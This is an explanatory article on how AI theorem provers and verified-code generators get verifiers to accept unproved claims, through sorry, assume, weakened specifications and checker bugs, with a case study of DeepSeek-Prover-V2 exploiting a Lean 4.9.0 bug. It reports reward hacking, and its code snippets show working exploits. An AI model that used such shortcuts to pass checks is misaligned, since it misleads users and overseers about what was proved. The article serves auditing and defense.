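# How often AI provers and verified-code generators use proof shortcuts under training pressure

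## What a proof shortcut is and how its rate is measured

Formal verification means writing a theorem, or a claim about what a program does, in a language precise enough for a computer to check the proof. A program called the verifier reads the proof, or a program with supporting annotations, and accepts or rejects it. Developers of AI systems that write proofs and verified programs now use these results in training. The model produces many attempts, and training makes outputs like the accepted ones more likely, so nobody has to grade the attempts by hand. For programs, the verifier's acceptance is also much stronger evidence than passing a test suite, because a proof covers all possible inputs and tests cover only some, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026).

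A proof shortcut is any way of getting a verifier to accept an output without proving the intended statement. For example, a model might leave a lemma unproved or weaken the requirement. If training rewards only acceptance, a shortcut gets the same reward as a proof. The measured rate of shortcuts depends heavily on what one counts and what one divides by.

### Lean, Dafny and Verus

Lean is an interactive theorem prover. A user states a theorem and then builds the proof, usually out of tactics, which are short commands that each transform the open goals until none remain. Lean translates the tactics into a complete proof term, which a small trusted core called the kernel checks. The word `sorry` is an escape hatch, a language construct that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. It closes any goal, and people use it as a placeholder. Lean records each use as an axiom named `sorryAx`,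 so the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends listing the axioms behind a theorem and checking that only Lean's three standard ones appear. The blue double check mark, the usual sign of success in the editor, is weaker evidence because it appears even when a lemma the theorem depends on contains `sorry`.

Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications, which formally state what a program must guarantee. A Dafny specification consists mainly of preconditions (`requires`), which every caller must satisfy, and postconditions (`ensures`), which must hold when the method returns. Dafny turns the program and its specification into logical conditions that an automated solver checks. The solver does much of the reasoning that a Lean user would write out, but it needs hints, most importantly loop invariants, which are facts that hold before a loop starts and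 after every pass through it.

Verus does a similar job for programs in Rust, a language for low-level systems software. It has the same two kinds of clause and checks each function separately. It erases specifications and proof text before compilation, so they don't slow the program down. The Verus guide's page *Preconditions (requires clauses)* gives the example of a function that multiplies an 8-bit number by eight. An 8-bit number can only hold values from −128 to 127, so Verus rejects the function without a precondition because the result might not fit. Verus accepts the function once a precondition limits the input to at least −16 and less than 16.

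The following Dafny method doubles a number by repeated addition, and Dafny accepts it.

```dafny
method Double(n: nat) returns (d: int)
  ensures d == 2 * n          // specification
{
  d := 0;                     // code
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n          // proof annotation
    invariant d == 2 * i      // proof annotation
  {
    d := d + 2;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Both invariants hold at the start, when `i` and `d` are zero. Each pass adds 2 to `d` and 1 to `i`, which keeps `d` equal to twice `i`. The loop stops once `i` is no longer less than `n`. Since `i <= n` still holds, `i` must equal `n`, and the postcondition follows. Without the line `invariant d == 2 * i`, Dafny rejects the method, although the code still doubles every number correctly. An accept-or-reject verdict therefore doesn't distinguish correct code with one missing annotation from incorrect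 code.

### From verdict to training signal

Expert iteration is the simpler of the two common ways to train a model on whether a verifier accepts its output. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) ran one proof search with the current model on each of about 25,000 statements from Lean's mathematical library. They fine-tuned the base model on the successful searches and used the result for the next round. Over eight rounds, the share of held-out library statements that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) used the same method, sampling 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements, or about 28 million proofs for the Lean compiler to check. *Compile to Compress* (2026) also uses expert iteration. It has the prover revise its failed attempts until one passes or the budget runs out, and trains on the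 successful sequences.

Both Polu and colleagues and *Goedel-Prover* accumulate accepted proofs across rounds, so a false success accepted once stays in the training data for every later round. When several proofs of a statement pass, *Goedel-Prover* picks one at random, so for an easy statement it will probably pick a genuine proof rather than an occasional shortcut. But when the model cannot yet prove a statement, only shortcuts can pass, and if any do, one is certain to enter the training set.

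Reinforcement learning uses the rejected attempts as well. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model samples a group of $G$ outputs, and each output receives a reward $r_i$. With a verifier as judge, the simplest reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

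$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in an output with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative, but limits how far a single update can go. If the verifier accepts four outputs in a group of eight, the accepted ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If it accepts only one, that output gets about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. In general, when a fraction $p$ of the group passes, each accepted output gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows as success becomes rarer. If every output fails, the rewards are all equal and the group provides no training signal.

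GRPO pushes a model toward a shortcut most strongly on the hardest problems, where the shortcut may be the only accepted output in its group. It has no way to discount a suspicious success. *DeepSeekMath* notes that methods of this family depend entirely on the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that the signal is reliable.

Training can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has produced it at least once. This is probably likely to happen, because programmers often put `sorry` and `assume` in unfinished work, and a model trained on a lot of Lean or Verus code will have been exposed to both.

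### Four kinds of shortcut

An admitted lemma is an intermediate claim that the author marks as accepted although it has no proof. In Lean it can look like this:

```lean
theorem key (n : Nat) : n < 5 := by sorry
theorem goal : 7 < 5 := key 7
```

The theorem `goal` is false, but its own line contains no `sorry`. Lean warns about `key`, and the axiom list for `goal` would include `sorryAx`, but a script that checks only whether the file compiles will report success. The Dafny equivalent is a lemma with no body. According to Dafny's manual, the verifier accepts such a lemma because there is nothing to check. Only the compiler reports a problem, and the attribute `{:axiom}` suppresses that report.

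An inserted assumption orders the solver to take something as fact. The Verus guide gives the extreme case, and Verus accepts both lines:

```rust
assume(false);
assert(2 + 2 == 5);
```

Any statement follows from a falsehood, so one such line makes the rest of the function verify, no matter what the code does. A subtler version assumes only the fact that needs proving, such as `assume d == 2 * n;` at the end of the doubling method. Dafny warns about every `assume`, but here too `{:axiom}` turns the warning off. Both languages also let programmers exempt a whole function body from checking. Verus programmers do this legitimately for input and output code, using the marker `external_body`, so whether such a construct counts as a shortcut depends on whether the task allowed it.

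With a weakened specification the proof is genuine, but the question has changed. The model receives the first of these lines and returns the second:

```dafny
ensures d == 2 * n    // as given
ensures d >= 0        // as returned
```

The method body `d := 0;` now verifies. Tightening a precondition works just as well because it excludes the difficult inputs. For example, a sorting method that requires an empty array is easy to prove correct. The Verus guide narrows the precondition of its multiplication example so that the code verifies, which is good engineering when the programmer is free to choose the specification. A model given a fixed specification is not free to change it.

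A spurious pass is any accepted output that does not prove the intended statement, and all the examples so far produce one. It can also come from a fault in the checker, without any escape hatch or edited specification in the text. In outline:

```lean
theorem target : hard_statement := by
  apply?
```

The tactic `apply?` searches Lean's library for a lemma that fits the goal, and it should not count as a proof when it finds none. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug sometimes let it report success although no theorem had gone through normal kernel checking, and proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, 2026). Searching the source for `sorry` does not reliably catch such proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) includes a proof of a Putnam competition problem that compiled and passed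 this kind of search, although its axiom list contained `sorryAx`.

The kernel itself can also have faults. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel soundness bug that people had found with the help of an OpenAI model, and that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues found through adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of the three to derive a contradiction in two separate ways, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. These bugs were found in deliberate searches rather than by accident during training, but they show that current models can find this kind of shortcut.

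### Correct proofs of badly written statements

Sometimes the model does everything right and the acceptance still means little, because the task came with a badly written formal statement. One version is the vacuous statement, which is provable only because its assumptions contradict each other or its conclusion says nothing:

```lean
theorem lucky (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 := by
  omega
```

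No natural number is below zero, so the hypothesis never holds and the tactic `omega` gives a valid proof of the theorem. Real benchmarks contain the same mistake in less obvious form. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for Lean. Its hypotheses were meant to state that a period was minimal, but they contradicted something Lean could prove in one step, so any conclusion would have followed. They stress that the kernel certifies the formal statement but does not check whether it matches the problem its author intended.

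In verified programming, the specification supplied with a task can itself be too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, describes a programming task whose postcondition required only a result of at least zero. The model wrote code that returned 0, and Dafny accepted it. This code is nearly identical to the weakened doubling method above, but the weak postcondition was already in the task, so a program that compares the returned specification with the original will find no difference.

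Tan calls this behavior specification hacking. The term is reasonable for that experiment because the prompts also described each task in ordinary English, which gave the model enough information to rule out 0 as the answer. A Lean prover that receives only a formal statement may not have that information. In both settings, whoever maintains the tasks has to fix the weak postcondition, because banning escape hatches will not. It therefore makes sense to count these cases separately from the four kinds of shortcut.

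### Strict success and the hack rate

Tan gives the clearest published definitions for counting shortcuts. A raw pass is an output that the verifier, as configured in the experiment, accepts. Strict success (a strict pass) adds two conditions:

$$\text{StrictSuccess} = \text{RawPass} \wedge \text{SpecPreserved} \wedge \text{NoForbiddenConstructs}$$

SpecPreserved requires that the protected parts of the task come back unchanged: method signatures, types, preconditions, postconditions, and any termination or framing annotations that the task supplied (framing annotations say which memory a method may read or modify). NoForbiddenConstructs rules out escape hatches such as `assume false` and the attribute `{:verify false}`, which switches verification off. The hack rate is then the probability that strict success fails, given a raw pass:

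$$\text{HackRate} = \Pr[\text{StrictSuccess} = 0 \mid \text{RawPass} = 1]$$

In other words, it is a shortcut rate with raw passes as the denominator.

This definition is practical because a program can compute it. The resulting hack rate is the share of accepted outputs that broke the rules of the task, which only approximates the share that prove nothing useful. It misses proofs that exploit a fault in the checker, because they preserve the specification and contain nothing on the forbidden list. It also misses the zero-returning program, whose specification was already too weak when the model received it. If the forbidden list is incomplete, for example because a filter looks for `assume` but not for lemmas without bodies, the reported rate will be too low. The rate can be too high when a model rewrites a postcondition in a logically equivalent form, which fails strict success even though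 the model gained nothing.

### Why the denominator matters

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 400, and 40 of those 400 are shortcuts. The shortcut rate is then 0.4% of attempts and 10% of raw passes. The rate per attempt measures how often the model produces an accepted shortcut. Users of the system usually need the rate per raw pass, which shows how far to trust an output that has passed. That rate is also the one that matters in expert iteration, where the raw passes become the training data.

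The choice can even reverse a trend. In this invented example, training makes the model much better at proving and also somewhat more prone to shortcuts:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Raw passes | 400 | 4,000 |
| Shortcuts among the raw passes | 40 | 200 |
| Shortcut rate, share of attempts | 0.4% | 2% |
| Shortcut rate, share of raw passes | 10% | 5% |

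One could write "shortcuts increased fivefold" or "the shortcut rate halved" about the same run.

A third possible denominator is the number of problems, which gives the share of problems with at least one shortcut. If the original 10,000 attempts were 100 tries at each of 100 problems, the 40 shortcuts might all fall on one problem or on 40 different ones. This share could therefore be anything from 1% to 40% without changing the other two rates.

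This matters because provers usually report their scores per problem. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which the verifier accepts at least one of k sampled attempts. More attempts mean more chances of an honest proof and also more chances of a spurious pass. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a spurious pass, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in k attempts is

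$$1 - 0.999^k$$

which is about 3% for k = 32 and 64% for k = 1,024. Take miniF2F, a common benchmark with 244 test problems, and suppose that 50 of them are beyond a model's real ability. At k = 32 the model would get credit for one or two of the 50 by accident. At k = 1,024 it would get credit for about 32, adding 13 percentage points to its score. On problems that the model can also solve honestly, a spurious pass leaves the score alone, so the damage falls on the hard problems where a new result looks most impressive.

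That calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption. Some shortcuts depend on features of the problem, such as a goal whose form triggers a bug. If one problem in ten carries a 1% chance per attempt and the rest carry none, the average is still 0.1% per attempt. The expected share of problems with a spurious pass is then just under 3% at k = 32, almost as before, but only about 10% at k = 1,024. To work out how much shortcuts inflate a pass@k score, we need to know how they are spread across problems as well as their rate per attempt.

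### Filters before scoring

Many evaluations now screen outputs before counting them. *LLM2Cert* (2026) locks the theorem statement with a hash, rejects any response that contains `sorry`, `admit` or a new axiom, and then checks the axioms used by any proof that compiles. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) accepts a submission only if it passes Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, confirms that it proves the identical statement from permitted axioms, and replays the proof through the kernel. This is a strict form of kernel audit, in which the kernel re-checks the finished proof and someone inspects the axioms it uses. The Lean Language Reference reserves Comparator for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The check still depends on the kernel being correct, which the bugs fixed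 in 2026 show is not guaranteed.

A filter changes what a published rate means. In the earlier example of 400 raw passes with 40 shortcuts, a filter that catches 35 shortcuts and wrongly rejects nothing leaves 365 outputs, including 5 shortcuts. A paper could then correctly report a shortcut rate of 10% among outputs the verifier accepted, or 1.4% among those that also passed the filter. All 40 shortcuts are evidence about the model's behavior, but only the 5 that passed the filter inflate its score. A paper that reports only filtered results may therefore give an accurate score without showing how often the model tried to use a shortcut.

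A rejection also doesn't always end work on a problem. *LLM2Cert* classifies a failed proof and sends the relevant evidence back to the model for up to six ordinary rounds of Lean repair, so a problem can show a shortcut in one round and a genuine proof in a later one. The shortcut rate for such a problem is zero if only final answers are counted, but above zero if every attempt is.

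## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the Lean 4.9.0 bug

In late April 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs, in two sizes: 7 billion and 671 billion parameters (7B and 671B). Its most noticed result was on PutnamBench, a benchmark of 658 Lean statements based on the Putnam competition, a difficult annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The 671B model solved 49 of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each, while the best earlier prover in DeepSeek's comparison had solved 8.

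DeepSeek also reported the surprising result that the 7B model had solved 13 problems the 671B model had not, which brought the combined total to 62. The smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, two items from Lean's library about the sizes of sets, which did not appear in the larger model's proofs. DeepSeek described this as "skill discovery" by reinforcement learning and printed two of the proofs in an appendix. Neither proves its theorem, because both rely on a bug in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used to check the model's output.

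### How readers found the problem

Jiang (2025) announced the PutnamBench score on 30 April in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the Lean community's Zulip forum that became the main record of what followed. Less than twenty hours later, a reader named Wang Jingting pointed out that both printed proofs used `apply?`, the tactic that searches Lean's library for a fitting lemma, and that nothing else in them meaningfully advanced the proof.

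One of the two concerns problem A4 from the 2005 competition. It starts from an n-by-n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If some a-by-b block of the matrix contains only ones, then ab is at most n, and the task is to prove this. Any real proof has to use the orthogonality. The model's proof ignores it and consists of this chain:

```
a * b  =  Cardinal.toNat (a * b)   -- true, but no progress
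       ≤  Cardinal.toNat n         -- "proved" by apply?
       =  n                        -- true, but no progress
```

`Cardinal.toNat` turns a cardinal, the size of a set, into a natural number. Here the proof converts numbers into cardinals and straight back, so the middle line restates the original theorem. Its only support is an `apply?` call that found nothing.

Jason Rute, who researches AI theorem proving, thought that either the benchmark problem was misstated or DeepSeek's proof-checking software had a bug, in which case all its scores might be too high. Pietro Monticone ran both proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and reported that they were incomplete. Auguste Poiroux then checked all the proofs DeepSeek had released for miniF2F, the older benchmark of competition problems, and at first reported no issues. Monticone replied that one of them also contained an incomplete `apply?`. Poiroux had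 missed it because his script relied on Lean's warning that a declaration uses `sorry`, and Lean 4.9.0 gave no such warning for this proof.

### Why Lean 4.9.0 stayed silent

Zhu (2025) traced the fault through Lean's source code in a second forum thread, *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*. The fault requires two conditions.

One cause of the bug is how `apply?` fails. The tactic is meant for interactive use. When no lemma finishes the goal, it lists partial suggestions and fills the gap with a placeholder, the axiom `sorryAx`, so that the user doesn't get an extra error about a goal they are still working on. Lean marks this placeholder as synthetic, meaning that Lean's own code inserted it. Code that inserts a synthetic placeholder is supposed to log an error first. Lean therefore hides any later error whose message contains such a placeholder, because that error would normally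 be a consequence of the one already logged. In Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` inserted the placeholder without logging an error.

Using `apply?` alone would not have gotten an invalid proof past DeepSeek's checker. When `apply?` is the entire proof of a simple false statement, Lean 4.9.0 warns that the declaration uses `sorry`.

The bug also involves an unresolved universe level. Lean arranges types in a hierarchy of levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes like that of the set of all sets. A proof must not depend on a level that is missing from the theorem's statement and that Lean cannot infer. `Cardinal.toNat` can introduce such a level because Lean has a separate type of cardinal numbers in every universe, and a statement about ordinary numbers does not determine which one to use.

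Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, reduced the combination to a few lines that need no library at all. With the names changed, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem bad : False := by
  have := Type _     -- a universe level that nothing determines
  apply?             -- finds no lemma, leaves a silent placeholder

example : False := bad    -- error: unknown identifier
```

Without the last line, Lean 4.9.0 reports no errors and no warnings for this file. It handles the theorem as follows:

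1. `apply?` closes the goal with a synthetic placeholder and logs no error.
2. Lean checks the universe levels, finds the undetermined one and raises an error.
3. The error message contains the synthetic placeholder, so Lean hides it.
4. The hidden error still stops work on the theorem. Lean never reaches the step that would pass the theorem to the kernel, add it to the environment (the collection of everything Lean has accepted so far) and warn about `sorry`.

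A program that checks only for errors and warnings treats the run as clean. But the theorem does not exist, which is why the last line of the example fails.

The kernel therefore never accepted an invalid proof. Lean's announcement of version 4.9.0 had told users that the kernel still checked every result, and this remained true of every theorem that entered the environment. Rute at first suggested that the model had found a soundness bug, a fault that lets the kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Massot, a mathematician on the forum, objected that the main fault was in an AI pipeline that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof, and Rute withdrew the term. Morrison called it a bad user interface bug, but also thought that any AI pipeline should confirm that the theorem it reports as proved is in the environment. She compared the case to a user redefining the word `theorem`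 so that it does nothing, after which Lean would accept a file that "proves" anything.

### Which versions of Lean had the bug

Some accounts of the incident give Lean 4.12.0 as the last affected version, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a fault in all versions before 4.20.0. Both are right, because the same weakness could be triggered in two ways.

The combination in DeepSeek's proofs worked up to Lean 4.12.0. Zhu identified the code change in 4.13.0 that stopped it. The check for stray universe levels now runs later, so Lean adds the theorem despite the error and shows the `sorry` warning. The change did not fix the underlying problem that `apply?` left its placeholder without logging an error. Zhu soon found that the placeholder could also hide an error in a recursive definition, even in the newest version of Lean at the time. Morrison announced a fix for that variant on 5 May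 2025, due in 4.20.0-rc3, a preview of version 4.20.0. DeepSeek's spurious proofs passed only because DeepSeek checked them with a version about ten months old, four releases before the one that would have exposed them.

Later versions of Lean have had other display bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that put blue check marks on a nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

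### Which checks would have caught it

Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of DeepSeek's prover and on early parts of V2, said that the previous version relied on Lean's warning messages to check proofs and that V2 should use the same method. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reviewed other checking methods for DeepSeek, and other participants tried most of them on the faulty proofs.

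| Check, run in Lean 4.9.0 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the text for `sorry` | Missed | The model wrote `apply?` instead |
| Compiling and looking for errors or `sorry` warnings | Missed | Lean hid the error and never reached the warning |
| lean4checker, which replays compiled theorems through the kernel | Missed | The theorem was not in the compiled file |
| `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms behind a theorem | Caught | Lean did not recognize the theorem's name |
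| Comparing the result with a reference statement | Caught | The expected theorem was missing |

The failure of lean4checker is the least expected of these, since Rute described it as generally the gold standard. It replays whatever theorems it finds, and it found none here. Checking a proof in the kernel is useful only together with a check that the right theorem is present. Both comparison tools that people tried include that second check. One, an autograder that Rob Lewis had written for students' homework, reported that the submission did not contain the declaration. The other was SafeVerify, written by a forum member called GasStationManager.

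People normally use `#print axioms` to look for `sorryAx`. It caught these three proofs by reporting each theorem as unknown, so a script that searched its output only for `sorryAx` would have passed all three. While investigating, forum members also found an unrelated bug in Lean 4.19.0 that made the same command report no axioms for a theorem that relied on `sorry`. Compiling that theorem does produce an error, so Zhu advised requiring both a clean compilation and a clean axiom list for the time being.

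A newer version of Lean would also have avoided the problem, and Poiroux remarked that the discussion would never have happened if DeepSeek had used 4.15.0. But upgrading can break existing proofs. When another participant, RexWang, reran the released miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because the library had since renamed the theorems they used. A team that trains on one version therefore has a practical reason to keep using it, which lets any bugs in that version keep affecting the reward.

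### How many proofs were spurious

Forum members identified three spurious proofs, one in the miniF2F release and the two that DeepSeek printed from PutnamBench.

DeepSeek had released one proof for each of the 439 miniF2F problems it counted as solved, 217 of the 244 in the test set and 222 of the 244 in the validation set. David Xu searched the files for `apply?` and found it in only one, from the validation set. That theorem says that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. The standard proof uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and the model had used `apply?` to "prove" a general version of that inequality. GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on the whole release overnight. SafeVerify rejected the `apply?` proof and could not finish checking one other, which needed almost 18 gigabytes of memory and passed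 on a larger machine.

One of the 439 released miniF2F proofs used a shortcut, a rate of 0.2%. DeepSeek's headline score of 88.9% came from the test set and did not change. The validation score fell from 222 of 244 (91.0%) to 221 (90.6%).

This rate covers one chosen proof per solved problem, so it doesn't measure how often the model tried `apply?`. The model could also prove most miniF2F problems legitimately, so a released proof was unlikely to be spurious.

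The evidence is much thinner for PutnamBench, the harder benchmark. Forum members could inspect only the two proofs by the 7B model that were printed in the paper, because DeepSeek had not released the rest. Zhu reproduced the bug with the proof of the 2005 problem, which compiled without errors or warnings. The other proof, of problem B4 from 2007, had broken indentation and would not run as printed. Zhu thought that DeepSeek had probably broken the indentation when copying the proof into the paper, and that the proof relied on the same bug.

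### Bounds for the 7B model

DeepSeek tested both models in two modes. In one, the model writes a plan and its reasoning before the Lean code, and in the other it writes the code directly. The table shows how many PutnamBench problems the models solved with three different numbers of attempts per problem.

| Mode and model | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning, 7B | 11 | 15 | 23 |
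| Without written reasoning, 671B | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| With written reasoning, 7B | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| With written reasoning, 671B | 22 | 33 | 49 |

The 23 in the first row is in doubt. If only the two printed proofs fail, 21 of the 23 are genuine and the shortcut rate is 9% of solved problems. If all 13 of the problems that the 671B model had not solved are spurious, 10 are genuine and the rate is 57%. The number of spurious proofs could be higher still, because the 671B model solved the other 10 problems, so genuine proofs of them exist, but the 7B model may not have found them.

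The rate of spurious solutions depends heavily on the denominator. DeepSeek excluded nine problems that were incompatible with Lean 4.9.0, so the 7B model made 1,024 attempts at each of 649 problems, about 665,000 in all. The 2 to 13 spurious solutions are 0.3% to 2% of the problems attempted. We can calculate only a minimum for the share of attempts, about three in a million, because DeepSeek did not report how many attempts on each problem passed.

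Two oddities in the table make the upper end of the range more plausible. Without written reasoning, the 7B model beat the 671B model at every number of attempts. It also did twice as well without written reasoning as with it. Neither happened on the other benchmarks in DeepSeek's paper. On the test set of ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate textbook problems, the 7B model solved 24.7% of problems at 1,024 attempts without written reasoning and 29.6% with it. The 671B model solved 31.2% without it. Both comparisons went the same way on miniF2F.

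For PutnamBench to fit this pattern, at least 8 of the 7B model's 23 solutions would have to be spurious to put it below the 671B model's 16, and all 13 would have to be spurious to put it below its own 11 with written reasoning. If only the two printed proofs were bad, both oddities would remain. This evidence is circumstantial and based on small counts, and a small model might have a real advantage on a few problems of a particular type. Still, 21 genuine solutions would need an explanation, while 10 would be roughly in line with the other benchmarks.

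### What DeepSeek corrected

The 671B model's PutnamBench score was corrected from 49 to 47 because of errors in two problem statements, not because of the exploit. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, reported in Jiang's thread on 3 June 2025 that he had run SafeVerify on all 49 proofs and all had passed. He then compared them with the original problems and found that slight mistakes in two of the Lean statements made them much too easy. After DeepSeek received the corrected statements, the count stood at 47 of 657. The two discounted proofs were correct proofs of flawed statements and are unrelated to the 7B model's two spurious proofs. Tsoukalas still called the model a step change in AI for mathematics. Later work uses the lower figure. For example, *Goedel-Prover-V2* cites it alongside its own result of 86 solved problems.

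DeepSeek addressed the exploit in a revised version of its paper, which forum members discussed on 4 August 2025. According to GasStationManager, DeepSeek acknowledges on page 10 that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems and says the 671B model's outputs do not show this behavior. "Several" suggests more than the two proofs already known, but neither GasStationManager nor Rute mentioned a corrected total for the 7B model. The original claim of 62 solved problems should therefore not be used, and the best available figure for the 7B model alone is about 10 to 21.

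DeepSeek also removed the faulty miniF2F proof from its download and lowered one entry in its validation results from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18. GasStationManager noticed that this entry was in a table of problems solved by the 671B model, and inferred that the larger model had used the exploit too.

That inference is doubtful. DeepSeek had explained that it collected its validation results throughout training, and that the finished 671B model then solved only two more problems, both from a different category than the spurious proof. The spurious proof was therefore for one of the 220 problems solved earlier, which make up 90.2% of the set. DeepSeek reports the same percentage for a training setup in which a general-purpose model split problems into smaller steps and a 7B prover solved them, so a 7B prover probably wrote the faulty step. The claim that the 671B model's PutnamBench proofs don't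 use `apply?` is better supported, because all 49 passed SafeVerify.

### Learned or met by chance

Participants in the thread mainly disagreed about whether training taught the model this trick or the model stumbled on it. Zhu initially favored chance, arguing that a model making huge numbers of attempts has to write `apply?` only once to come across the trick, and that the faulty miniF2F proof might have contained an unresolved universe level for unrelated reasons.

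Zhu changed his mind the next day, after working out that `Cardinal.toNat` was part of the exploit. The 7B model had brought it in "completely out of the blue", in a problem about ordinary whole numbers where it serves no mathematical purpose. It supplies the stray universe level that stops Lean from printing its warning. DeepSeek reported that the model used it frequently. Zhu concluded that DeepSeek's section on skill discovery needed to be rewritten, because the skill was exploiting a bug in the proving environment.

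The best objection came from Rute, who pointed out that a model that had learned that `apply?` plus a universe level closes any goal could have "solved" everything, yet only one of 439 released miniF2F proofs used the trick. Leni Aniva, who develops another tool for connecting AI systems to Lean, answered that DeepSeek had probably not trained the model long enough for the trick to replace all other approaches. The PutnamBench figures are consistent with the model still using the trick only rarely. The 7B model solved 23 problems, eight of which took between 128 and 1,024 attempts. If those eight solutions were spurious, the trick probably succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts at these problems.

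The training process also appears to have accepted at least one such proof, since the spurious miniF2F proof was among the results DeepSeek collected during training. The 7B model did unexpectedly well in the mode without written reasoning, which DeepSeek trained by expert iteration, a method that feeds accepted proofs back into the training data. Xin added that he had never seen `apply?` in the previous version's proofs. This is consistent with V2 having learned the shortcut in training, although V2 also differed from its predecessor in many other ways.

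The most likely account draws on both views. The first success was probably an accident, and later rounds of training made the combination more common. This could happen without the model representing the bug in any way. Confirming the account would require counts of how often the combination appeared at successive stages of training, which the forum did not have.

GasStationManager expected any prover trained by reinforcement learning to use an exploit if it found one during exploration, and he thought the next exploit might get past `#print axioms` too. He advised laboratories to put the safest available proof check inside the training loop, even if it slows training, because much of the computing budget will already have been spent by the time they repair a model.

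## Audits of released Lean proofs and of the benchmarks they solve

The forum members checked DeepSeek's proofs over a few days, with whatever tools they could get running on Lean 4.9.0. In the 2026 paper *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu turned this kind of checking into a reusable program and ran it on every proof that the developers of three provers had published.

Two of ProofGate's four checks concern the proof. One lists the axioms behind each theorem that the kernel has accepted, and the other searches the proof text for banned tactics. The remaining two concern the problem. One looks for counterexamples to the statement, and the other estimates how well the Lean statement matches the original English. The checks of the proofs gave these results:

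| Released miniF2F proofs | Number | Pass if the compiler is trusted | Pass without trusting the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, test and validation sets | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B, test set | 197 | 197 | 186 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 0 | – | – |

None of the 635 proofs depended on `sorry`, and the only extra axioms were ones that express trust in Lean's compiler.

Yang and colleagues found that the files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs contained only the benchmark statements, each with `sorry` where the proof should be. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports miniF2F scores of 88.1% and 90.4%. The missing proofs are not evidence that these scores are wrong, but nobody outside the team can use this release to check the roughly 215 proofs behind the lower score. The developers did release the model, so anyone can generate new proofs and check those.

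### Are the 438 DeepSeek proofs the original 439 minus one?

The proof missing from the audited set is almost certainly the one that relied on the `apply?` bug, since DeepSeek later deleted that proof. The audit result also rules out the main alternative, that the faulty proof stayed in and a different one was missing. Yang and colleagues checked each proof against the library version its prover had used, and an axiom check rejects the faulty proof in that setup. The audit would therefore have recorded a failure if the faulty proof had still been in the set.

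The perfect DeepSeek result mostly repeats an earlier finding. In May 2025, RexWang reported in Jiang's forum thread that every released proof except the `apply?` one had passed an axiom check. The Kimina result is more informative because no one in that thread had checked the Kimina proofs.

### Eleven proofs that trust the compiler

The eleven Kimina proofs that fail the stricter standard are exactly the ones that use the tactic `native_decide`. A computer can settle some mathematical statements by running a procedure that returns true or false. Lean's ordinary tactic for this, `decide`, has the kernel run the procedure, which is safe but can be very slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the procedure to machine code and runs that. If the result is true, Lean accepts the statement by relying on an extra axiom, which in effect asserts that the compiled program gave the right answer.

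One miniF2F problem shows why a prover might use this. The task is to prove that exactly 11 positive integers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. DeepSeek's proof has Lean verify the count by direct computation, which needed almost 18 gigabytes of memory. A compiled program could do the same count almost instantly.

Unlike `sorry`, `native_decide` runs a computation that would settle the question, but the kernel does not independently check the result. Anyone who relies on that result also has to trust Lean's compiler, including any hand-written code that the compiler substitutes for a Lean function. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that bugs in both the compiler and the substituted code have led to proofs of `False`. A prover could in principle learn to exploit such a bug, but the audit shows only that eleven proofs used `native_decide`, not that any of them exploited one.

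A strict checker rejects these proofs whether or not the theorem is true. SafeVerify, the comparison tool that forum members used on DeepSeek's proofs, permits only Lean's three standard axioms. When forum member Oleg Murk gave it a `native_decide` proof that 2 + 2 = 4, the tool rejected it.

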